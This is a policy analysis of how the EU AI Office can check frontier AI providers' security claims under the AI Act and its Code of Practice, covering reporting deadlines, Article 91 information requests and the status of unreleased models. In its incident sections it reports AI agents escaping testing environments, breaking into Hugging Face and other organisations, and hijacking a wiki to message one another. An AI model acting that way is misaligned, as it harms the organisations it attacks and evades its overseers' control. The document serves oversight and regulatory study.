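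The presumption of conformity applies only to a provider that follows the standard, and someone has to check whether it does. The Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems before they reach the market, carried out by an outside body in some cases and by the provider in others. It has no such procedure for general-purpose models. Unless a provider chose to hire an auditor, the AI Office would have only the provider's word that it complied. A standard would give the office a better list of things to check, but the office would still need the powers to check them.

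## What do providers report about their security without being asked?

A provider that has signed the Code sends the AI Office three kinds of document without being asked. The Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general. The Model Report covers a single model, or several closely related ones. The provider also sends a serious incident report when something has gone badly wrong. Ordinary technical documentation goes to the AI Office only on request, under the Code's transparency chapter (reproduced in Alexander Zacherl's unofficial online edition).

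Of the three, the Act itself requires only incident reports. Article 55 doesn't set a date by which providers outside the Code must show that their security is adequate, or list what they must submit.

For signatories, the rules are in the safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025):

| | Framework | Model Report | Serious incident report |
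|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Reaches the AI Office | Within five business days of the company's final approval | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | Two to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm |
| Updates | After a review at least every 12 months | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
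| Redactions | None | Only where national security law requires them | Only where other EU law requires them |
| Publication | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | A summary, on the same condition | Not required |

### The Framework

A signatory must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The Framework must outline which security measures the company would need at each "systemic risk tier", a level of dangerous capability that the company defines itself. For example, a company might write that only named staff can access a model's weights once the model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

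This is useful to the AI Office because the company commits itself before it faces the pressure of a launch. If the model reaches the tier and hundreds of people still have access, the company has broken its own rule. But the Framework is a plan, so an official who reads it learns little about what protects the weights today.

The yearly review would be more informative, because the signatory must record any instances where it failed to follow its Framework, and why. It must also bring the review forward if, for example, its security measures have become materially less effective. However, the Code requires signatories to send the AI Office only the Framework and its updates. If the review leads to a new version of the Framework, a changelog explains what changed and why. The Code does not mention sending the review itself, so an official who wants the list of lapses has to ask for it.

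### What a Model Report must contain about security

The Model Report is the main account of how a provider protects a particular model. Its security content consists of:

- the Security Goal, which names the attackers the company means to keep out;
- a description of all the security measures in place;
- an explanation of how they meet the Security Goal, including how far they match international standards or guidance such as RAND's report;
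- a justification for each substitute, if the company replaced any of the measures listed in the Code's appendix;
- an outline of new or materially changed security measures planned for future models;
- any available reports from independent outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

Only the last item comes from someone other than the provider, and a report may lack it because the Code does not always require an outside review.

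The Code does not require the company to attach system logs, network plans, the register of stored copies or the results of its internal red-teaming. The company also does not have to state how many people have access to the weights.

The same report must contain much more evidence about the model's behaviour. When a signatory tests whether its model could help with a cyberattack, it must report all relevant results, explain how it scored them, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can then ask for more samples. The signatory must also describe the limitations of its safety measures, such as filters on dangerous requests, but the Code has no equivalent rule for security measures.

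There are reasonable arguments for some of this difference. A file that combined network plans with a list of known weaknesses would be very valuable to a thief, and it is much easier to take a random sample of a model's answers than of a company's defences. But neither argument explains why the report can omit the date and outcome of a safeguard's last test. Those details would tell an attacker very little once the company had fixed any problems the test found.

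Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety claims depend on the provider's decisions about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that the provider does not have to disclose these as decisions. The same applies to security claims. A provider could report that "testers did not obtain the weights" whether its red team gave up after two weeks or after six months.

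The report may also arrive late. To use the 15-day extension, a signatory must send an interim report without delay, and the AI Office must believe the signatory is acting in good faith. The interim report must cover the reasons for releasing the model and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the security items listed above. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office receives a description of its security. The weights have typically existed for some time by then, and a thief could have taken them at any point since training.

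The rules on updates also focus more on changes to the model than on changes to its security. A signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. If it laid off half its security team during that time, it would owe an update only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the layoffs materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The signatory makes that judgement first, and the AI Office may not know about the layoffs.

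The exception for national security law could matter most for attacks by states. An intelligence agency might tell a provider that foreign hackers had targeted its network, and the law might bar the provider from passing this on. The provider's report to the AI Office would then omit the most relevant evidence.

The public sees even less, because a published summary only has to describe the measures at a high level, and the signatory can remove anything that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

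### A report that meets the rules

The following extract is invented, but it covers what the Code requires for one safeguard:

> The security measures protect the model against non-state external threats, insider threats and opportunistic attacks by state agencies. Access management covers all devices that store model weights. If anyone copies weights to an unmanaged device, the system alerts the security team, which responds at any hour. The team would therefore stop unauthorised copying before a usable share of the weights left the network. This measure follows the Code's default and is in line with RAND's guidance for security level 3.

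The extract gives the goal, the measure, why the measure meets the goal, and a comparison with outside guidance. There is no substitute measure to justify.

Suppose engineers moved some of the weights to a new storage cluster and nobody connected it to the alert system. The employee who drafted the report relied on the company's written policy and did not know about the gap. The report is wrong, although nobody lied, and the AI Office receives the same paragraph it would have received if the alerts worked everywhere.

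A company could make its Model Report easier to check by adding the results of a security test, for example: "In March, testers copied a decoy file from each of the 14 storage clusters. Alerts arrived from 13 of them within six minutes, and the company has since repaired the other." An official could then ask for the test record, compare the 14 clusters with the register of stored copies, or ask for the test to be repeated. These details would also make the report more credible, but a signatory that leaves them out has still complied.

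Several civil society groups argued in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify them (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their examples were computing power and evaluation results. Security claims are arguably harder to verify than either, since an evaluator with access to a model can at least rerun an evaluation.

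### Does a provider have to report stolen weights?

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

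The first report covers the dates, the harm, the known chain of events and the company's response. A root cause analysis can follow, and the company must state what information it still lacks. The European Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

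The five-day category includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary extends this term to access or transfer by "an unauthorised actor", so it covers a human thief as well as a model that copies itself out, and even an intruder who opened the files without copying them. On this reading, a signatory that discovers a theft on Monday must report it by Saturday.

The Act makes this less certain, because its definitions override the glossary's. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A quiet theft may lead to none of these for months. It might count as serious harm to property, but the owner still has the original files.

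A signatory that kept quiet about a theft for weeks would have a weak defence, because the Code explicitly covers theft and sets a deadline for reporting it. A provider outside the Code could more easily defend the same delay. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle the matter. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes it as covering the separate duty for high-risk AI systems under Article 73.

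Both duties depend on the provider noticing. If a company never discovers that someone has copied its weights, the five days never start.

### The dispute over RubyGems

No public case has yet tested the rule on stolen weights, but OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives some idea of how a provider may interpret "serious". In September, independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation.

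A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report it. OpenAI did report an apparently more serious incident from July, in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Euractiv took this as a sign that OpenAI interprets the reporting duty narrowly.

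Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends partly on disputed facts. If the agents only downloaded public files, there was nothing to report. If they tried to break in and failed, the Code would probably class this as a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss does not require its own report, but it can require an update to the Model Report, and it belongs in the incident report if a connected serious incident follows. A successful break-in would look much more like the serious cybersecurity breach that a signatory must report within five days. The AI Office would need OpenAI's records to tell these cases apart, but because OpenAI decided that no report was due, it did not have to send them.

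The timing adds a complication, because in May the Commission could not yet enforce the duty.

In a second case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this incident either. But The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who said on 7 September that a report had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the same account, citing Reuters, so OpenAI probably did file one. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported without undue delay.

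The Next Web also notes that nobody has shown measurable harm from the wiki takeover, and that the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting an incident without harm. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, as they did the RubyGems incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. It is also disputed whether the reporting duty covers models that a provider has never released.

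OpenAI has since announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster. This may lead to more disclosures, but OpenAI still sets the threshold for reporting. Voluntary disclosures also don't always satisfy the AI Office. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about their summer incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

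### Channels that do not depend on the provider

The Act gives three groups of people a way to reach the AI Office without going through the provider. Downstream providers, the companies that build products on a model, can lodge a complaint under Article 89. They must describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why they believe the model's provider has infringed them. Such a company might notice another customer's data in its account, or a flaw in the interface that reveals more than it should. It would rarely know how the provider stores the model's weights, and it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

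The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. After an alert, the Commission may use its investigative powers once it has informed the AI Board, which represents the member states. The panel could act quickly if, for example, researchers found a closed model's weights for sale on a criminal forum. But its members do not work inside providers' networks, so they would usually learn of a weakness only after it had visible effects.

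Employees are better placed to report security gaps. For example, an engineer who knows that nobody connected a new storage cluster to the alert system can report this through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, even if the provider wrote in its Model Report that alerts cover every device. Article 87 applies the EU's directive on whistleblower protection to reports of infringements of the Act. But the directive takes effect through member states' national laws, so it may give little practical help to an engineer employed in California, where many of the people who secure these models work.

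The Code adds some loose protection for whistleblowers. Signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Code lists indicators of one without making each a separate commitment. The indicators include not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true, and reminding staff every year of the company's whistleblower policy.

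An employee's report is also only one person's account, and the employee may be mistaken or have a grievance. But it can be specific, which a Model Report seldom is. If an engineer says which cluster the weights were moved to and in which month, the AI Office knows which records to ask for.

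## What security evidence can the AI Office demand?

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request information from a provider and requires the provider to answer. The Commission needs neither an open case nor a suspicion that the provider has broken the law. The Implementing Regulation (European Commission, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026) confirms that the Commission can use its investigative powers before it starts the proceedings that may end in a fine. An official who finds a Model Report vague can therefore ask for the records behind it.

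### What the Commission can ask for

The European Commission's text of Article 91 covers the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

For security, the Commission's power to request additional information matters more than its power to request the documentation the Act requires. The technical documentation under Article 53 covers how the provider designed and trained the model, not who can access the weights. Article 55 requires providers to document serious incidents and their adversarial testing of the model, but not their cybersecurity. A provider outside the Code might therefore have no security documentation required by the Act. It would still have access lists, contracts and logs, like any company of its size, and the Commission can request those as additional information.

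The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum for the deadline.

The provider only has to supply the information officials request, so the usefulness of its answer depends on how well they specify it. If they write "describe your access controls", they will probably get another paragraph like the one in the Model Report. They could instead ask for a list of every account, human or automated, that could read the complete weights on 1 September 2026, exported directly from the system that grants the permissions. They could then compare this list with other records.

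To ask such a precise question, officials need to know which systems the provider uses and what those systems record. They can find out in a structured dialogue, which the AI Office may hold with the provider before the Commission sends a request. Article 91 doesn't describe what happens in this dialogue. A few hours with the provider's engineers could establish where the weights are stored, how long the company keeps its logs and which terms it uses.

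The dialogue also gives the provider notice. A company that learns in June which records the AI Office wants to see can remove unneeded permissions before the request arrives in August. This improves the company's security but hides its state when the company wrote its Model Report. The office could address this by requesting records from before the dialogue began. Another weakness is that the provider's answers in a dialogue are voluntary, since Article 91 attaches the warning about fines only to the request.

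The main limit in the AI Act is that any additional information requested must be necessary for assessing compliance. EU competition law suggests others, although they may not carry over to the AI Act. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can compel a company to provide facts and existing documents, even incriminating ones, but not answers that would amount to admitting an infringement. By analogy, the Commission could require a provider to say how many people can copy the weights, but not why its security was inadequate.

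The Court also protects a company's correspondence with independent lawyers about its defence. This could matter after a break-in, because American companies often have their lawyers hire the investigators, partly to keep the findings confidential. But the Court's traditional rule covers only lawyers qualified in Europe.

### Who has to answer

The Commission can send a request only to the provider of the model concerned, and the provider or its representative must answer. (Providers from outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it.)

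Cloud hosts, auditors and former employees don't fit the definition of a provider in the European Commission's text, because they don't place the model on the market under their own name. The Commission therefore cannot use Article 91 to make them answer. Its power is wider under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which also lets it question other businesses and professionals, explicitly including auditors, who may know about a suspected infringement.

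The gap is probably most serious for cloud hosts. Many developers run their models in data centres that belong to another company, which keeps the visitor records and employs the technicians. Some of these hosts, such as Amazon and Google, also provide their own models. But the Commission can ask only for what it needs to assess "the provider" in question, so on the natural reading it could ask Amazon about Amazon's own models but not about a customer's.

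The Commission can still ask the provider to get the host's records. For high-risk AI systems, Article 21 gives authorities access to logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", meaning the provider's, according to the online copy *EU AI Act*. Article 91 contains no such restriction. A provider could reply that it cannot obtain the host's records, which seems fair if its contract gives it no right to them. If the contract does give it that right, the Commission could reasonably expect the provider to use it.

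The AI Office can get an auditor's final report from the provider, but it can get the auditor's working papers from the provider only if the provider has a copy. Those papers would show how many machines the auditor sampled and which findings it dropped after discussion.

Former employees can only volunteer what they know, for example through the whistleblower tool. The same is largely true of current employees, because under Article 91 the company answers through the people authorised to represent it. The AI Office cannot choose which engineer replies, and an engineer who knows about, for example, an unmonitored storage cluster may never see the question. Lawyers may send the answer, but the company remains fully responsible if it is wrong.

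The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. The panel acts through a rapporteur, with the approval of at least a third of its members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

### Simple requests and binding ones

Mätzler notes that the AI Office's first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Competition law and the Digital Services Act also use this term, and both let the Commission either send a simple request or demand information by formal decision. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to either one, but it can fine a company for not answering only if it has issued a decision.

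Euractiv describes a similar sequence for the AI Act. If a company doesn't answer a first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

Article 91 itself mentions only one kind of request and says that the provider "shall supply the information requested", which suggests that even the first request is binding. Pisonero Hernández reported that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said before August that requests "will become mandatory" once the powers took effect. The two steps therefore look like the Commission's own choice of procedure. The choice is cautious, since a provider fined for ignoring a "simple" request could argue that the title had misled it.

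The distinction matters less for finding out whether a security claim is true, because every request includes the warning about misleading answers. The main drawback of a second round is the delay, during which the provider may delete old logs. The European Commission's rules also allow it to reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

### Checking one claim against the records

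Suppose a provider writes in its Model Report that "no single employee can copy the full weights". The claim is about bribed or disgruntled insiders. A common way to make it true is to require a second person's approval before anyone can export weights from storage.

The AI Office would first have to find out what the sentence means. "Employee" might leave out contractors and the cloud host's technicians. "Copy" might mean only downloads to a laptop, or it might include transfers between the company's own servers. "Full" could be the most misleading word, because a thief doesn't need the full weights. A compressed version that stores each weight in four bits instead of sixteen takes up a quarter of the space and often works nearly as well. The office can include these questions in its request, since the answers are necessary for assessing the claim.

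It could then ask for five kinds of document:

| Document | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access policy | The company has a rule that exports need two people | Whether any system enforces the rule |
| Access lists | Who had permission to request, approve or read what on a given date | Whether people can get round the permissions, and whether the list covers every system |
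| Logs | Which exports took place, and who approved them | What people could have done but did not, and anything the system did not record |
| Attack-exercise reports | Whether testers who started with one employee's access obtained the weights | Routes the testers did not try, and changes since the exercise |
| Incident records | Known occasions when the control failed | Failures that nobody noticed or wrote down |

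Suppose the AI Office receives the documents, and the policy requires one person to request each export and another to approve it. The access list shows 12 employees who can request exports and nine who can approve them, with three names in both groups. If those three could approve their own requests, the claim that every export needs two people would be false. The AI Office asks for the approval software's settings, which show that employees can't approve their own requests. The logs show 31 exports in the past year, each with different names for the requester and approver.

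The incident records, however, show that in March an engineer working alone restored the weights from a backup during an outage, using an emergency account that bypassed the approval software. The company replies that it has since split the emergency password between two people. If the company was already making its claim in March, the claim was false then, though it may be true now.

A bigger question is whether an administrator of the servers that run the model could copy the weights out of memory and off the network. The weights are normally in readable form in those servers' working memory. Six employees have administrator accounts, and they need no approval to log in because they have to fix faults at night. In the last attack exercise, the testers spent three weeks trying to obtain the weights from a researcher's account and failed, but none of them started with an administrator's account.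 None of the documents establishes whether such an attempt would succeed, so somebody would have to test it.

Documents can disprove this claim with one good counterexample, but they cannot fully prove it, because it concerns what employees are able to do, and most records show what the company has decided or what employees have done. Documents are most useful in combination. If a name appears in the logs but not on the access list, the list is incomplete, and an official with only one of the two documents would miss this.

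An official should also ask for original records where possible. An employee who summarises the logs in a memo can leave out unfavourable entries, perhaps without meaning to. It is much harder to fake the original logs so that they still agree with the staff list, the approval software and the building's entry records, and doing so would be difficult to explain as an honest mistake.

### Can the Commission make a provider create evidence?

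Some of the evidence in this example might not exist when the request arrives. Someone may have to query a database to compile the access list, and the company may never have held an attack exercise. Article 91 does not explicitly say whether a provider must create evidence it does not already have.

There is a strong case that the AI Office can require written explanations and database queries. Article 91 lists "additional information" separately from documentation that the provider has already drawn up, so the term must cover more than finished documents. Competition law also supports this reading. The chip maker Qualcomm argued that the Commission was shifting investigative work onto the company, including by asking for information that it did not keep in the normal course of business. Qualcomm lost in 2019 and again on appeal in 2021.

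A new attack exercise is different because it would produce information that nobody has yet. If Article 91 covered such exercises, the Commission could order almost any experiment by letter, which would make its separate power under Article 92 to evaluate models partly redundant. The Commission could reply that "any additional information" is broad, and that copying a decoy file to see whether an alert goes off takes less work than compiling a year of logs. That is a fair argument for small checks, but the provider would probably have the better argument against an exercise that takes weeks and costs hundreds of thousands of euros.

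Even so, the Commission can learn from missing evidence. If it asks for the results of every test of the two-person rule and there have been none, the provider has to say so or risk a fine. The reply shows that the provider made its claim without testing the rule, which is relevant to whether its protection is adequate, although it doesn't show that the rule fails.

Expecting such requests could also lead a provider to keep its attack exercises gentle, or to discuss the results by phone instead of writing them down. The Code's red-teaming measure, which sets no fixed interval, only partly counteracts this.

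Companies often delete detailed logs after some months because they take up a lot of space. Article 91 contains no duty to preserve records, so a provider that followed its normal deletion schedule before the request arrived might have no logs left to hand over.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The first requests went out on 24 August 2026. Two days later, Euractiv published an interview about them with Virkkunen, who said the Commission wanted to make sure providers had good cybersecurity and good protection for the physical infrastructure of their models. She described this as above all a question of how providers reduce the risk of humans or AI stealing the model.

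The questions also covered how much access providers give outside evaluators, what they do with security recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The question about recommendations is useful for checking security claims because a provider that answers it fully has to disclose what outsiders found. The AI Office can then ask for evidence that the provider fixed it.

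Virkkunen later told the scientific panel that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission has described only the topics of its questions, so it is impossible to tell whether it asked for logs and access lists or only for descriptions.

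The AI Office also sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some later coverage merges the two sets of requests, such as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), which mentions requests to more than 30 companies about both copyright and security risks. Euractiv's account, which separates them, is more likely to be right because it comes from the interview with Virkkunen, and because Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier also described two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. If Euractiv is right, the number of companies that received security questions is not public and is probably much smaller than 30.

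The requests also seem not to have gone to some of the most important developers. Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the news agency Agence Europe reported that the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office. As of mid-September, the Commission had not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Starting with the companies it knew less about was a sensible use of a small staff. But if OpenAI and Anthropic had described their security only in informal talks, the AI Office was relying on statements they made without being warned about fines.

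### The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

By October, the Commission had sent formal requests to both companies. In the interview on which the news agency dpa-AFX based its 9 October report, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. (Whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing is disputed.)

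According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission asked the companies about all instances in which their models had breached containment, whether these had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. It adds that the panel had contributed questions since its special meeting on 9 October. dpa-AFX reported the requests on the day of the special meeting, so the AI Office probably sent the questions in more than one round. In November, Uuk summarised a report that the Commission had asked for more information, including about signs that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

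Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's summary of that article does not give the office's reasons, but the questions suggest some. A company that volunteers documents about an incident chooses which incident to write about, so the AI Office would still not know how many others there had been. The company may also say little about victims in the EU, or describe what went wrong without showing what has changed. Leaving things out is riskier for a company when it is answering a formal request.

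The requests were about models escaping their testing environments, but they also bear on the theft of weights. If a model can leave a testing environment, weights might be able to leave through the same gap in its boundary. In each case, a diagram or policy could have described the environment as closed, and an official who read it would have had no reason to doubt it.

Even an honest company would find it hard to answer the question about "all instances" completely, because it can list only the breaches it noticed. The AI Office could look for others in the records of the organisations that the agents attacked, but it would have to ask for their voluntary cooperation because they are not the provider. In early December, the Commission told Bloomberg that it was still assessing both companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,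 2026).

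## Do the powers reach models that have not been released?

The Commission can request only the information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. If the security duty in Article 55 doesn't yet apply to a model, the AI Office has no obvious ground for asking who can copy its weights.

A company's most valuable weights often belong to a model it has not yet released. Pistillo (2025), who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and that the models companies use internally are often their most capable. In October 2026, the scientific panel warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting.

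California's law on frontier AI explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The AI Act has no such explicit rule, and some of its provisions suggest that it covers internal use while others suggest that it does not.

### The case for exemption

Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. It also applies to companies that put AI systems (the tools and products built around models) into service, which can include a company's own use. There is no mention of putting models into service, so a company that keeps a model to itself seems to fall outside Article 2(1).

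Article 2 also contains two exemptions for research. The first, Article 2(6), covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow, and compares it with the EU's chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive in order to study deception, but not a model that helps engineers build the next commercial model. Pistillo concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because some pure science is done on a huge scale and it is hard to predict which findings will end up in a product.

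Article 2(8) is a bigger obstacle for the Commission because it exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Recital 25 (as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms that this includes research aimed at a product. Training a model and testing it before launch are the most obvious examples.

Two other passages support the exemption. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Recital 97 says providers' obligations "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". The European Commission's own public guidance page, *Scope and objectives*, also says that research and development before release are not subject to the Act, and a provider's lawyers would presumably quote it.

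### The case for coverage

Recital 115 calls for security along a model's entire life cycle, "if appropriate". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that life cycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities, and includes any further development by the provider, before or after release. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

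The duty to notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk also starts before release. Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission expects providers to estimate this before the large training run begins, so the duty can apply before that run starts. If Article 2(8) removed everything before release from the Act, part of Article 52 would have no effect. A provider could reply that the legislators made this early duty explicit and included nothing similar in Article 55.

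Recital 97 also covers internal use. In Mishcon de Reya's copy, the obligations do not apply to a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets this to mean that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The 2025 guidelines are more cautious, and their examples of placing a model on the market include internal use only if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

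Signatories of the Code go further by committing to secure their models along the entire life cycle, which the Code takes to include development before release, and to continue development only if the systemic risks are acceptable. The Code cannot extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover. But a signatory that left its training servers unprotected would have broken its commitment, and it could not easily argue that the commitment applied only after release.

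### The dispute over escaped agents

In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, so lawyers soon questioned whether the Act applied. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said that if an agent escapes from a test, it is "a bit of a stretch" to say the company has put it into service.

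*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers while a company is still testing a model. Gori called the Act "product legislation", built around the moment of release. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the Commission has the powers it needs but that the AI Office lacks political backing and resources.

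The Commission has described its position in two ways. In September, it told Soares's publication, Tech Policy Press, that the obligations apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". In October, an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face incident as an example, and Euronews noted that it had affected customers in the EU.

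These statements are compatible if the duties apply throughout but the Commission chooses not to enforce them until something gets outside the company. But the official's test is hard to find in the Act. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. An agent that breaks into a server may affect the market without anyone having supplied it.

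The Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions probably don't help the Commission either. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which concerns hospitals, explains that such testing can fall within the Act even before release. But it describes planned tests outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, so an accidental escape would be hard to count as one.

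According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in December that although the Act exempts research, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument does not require treating an escape as a release, because it concerns what the company did beforehand. But it assumes that the duty to assess risks applies during internal research, which Scannell denies. The argument would be stronger if the company later sold the same model in the EU, since the failure would then have occurred during the life cycle of a model the Act clearly covers.

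The official's test would work badly for stolen weights. The theft of an unreleased model may have no visible effect on the EU market until somebody uses the copy, perhaps months later. If the AI Office waited for that effect, it would only examine the company's security after the theft.

Under the EU's directive on product liability, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether that should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should look at what the provider did to prevent it. Any provider whose model is stolen can say it didn't want the theft, so a security duty means little unless regulators check the provider's precautions.

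### A model in training that will be sold in the EU

Suppose a company starts a training run of 10^26 operations in January and plans to sell the model in the EU from September. The duty to notify clearly applies before the launch. The best-supported view is that the security duty also covers the training period, at least once the company has released the model. A duty that began at launch would protect very little, because a thief could copy the finished weights before then.

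This can be reconciled with Article 2(8). The exemption leaves the company free to research and test a model before release, but it need not excuse the company from explaining how it protected a model that it then sells. Recital 25 gives this reading some support, because it preserves the duty to comply when a system resulting from such research reaches the market. But the recital refers to systems rather than models, and a court that read Article 2(8) literally could still side with the company.

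The AI Office is therefore in a stronger position after the launch. If it asks for the access logs in March, the company can object that the Act doesn't yet apply, and fining it for refusing would be legally risky. In October, the office can ask for the same logs with much more confidence, provided the company still has them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the company could raise the same objection to an evaluation. Until the launch, the office would depend largely on cooperation, which the Commission's guidelines encourage during training.

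If someone stole the weights in June, the company should probably report it. The guidelines count the theft of weights as a serious incident, so the Commission would very likely treat a quiet theft as one, though a court could disagree.

### A model the company keeps for itself

The case for exemption is stronger if the company never intends to release the model, but it also depends on how and where the company uses the model. A model that screens customers' requests for signs of abuse is arguably essential to a service, so under the guidelines the company has placed it on the market. This is less clear for a model that designs experiments for the company's researchers, since the company could sell its current products without it.

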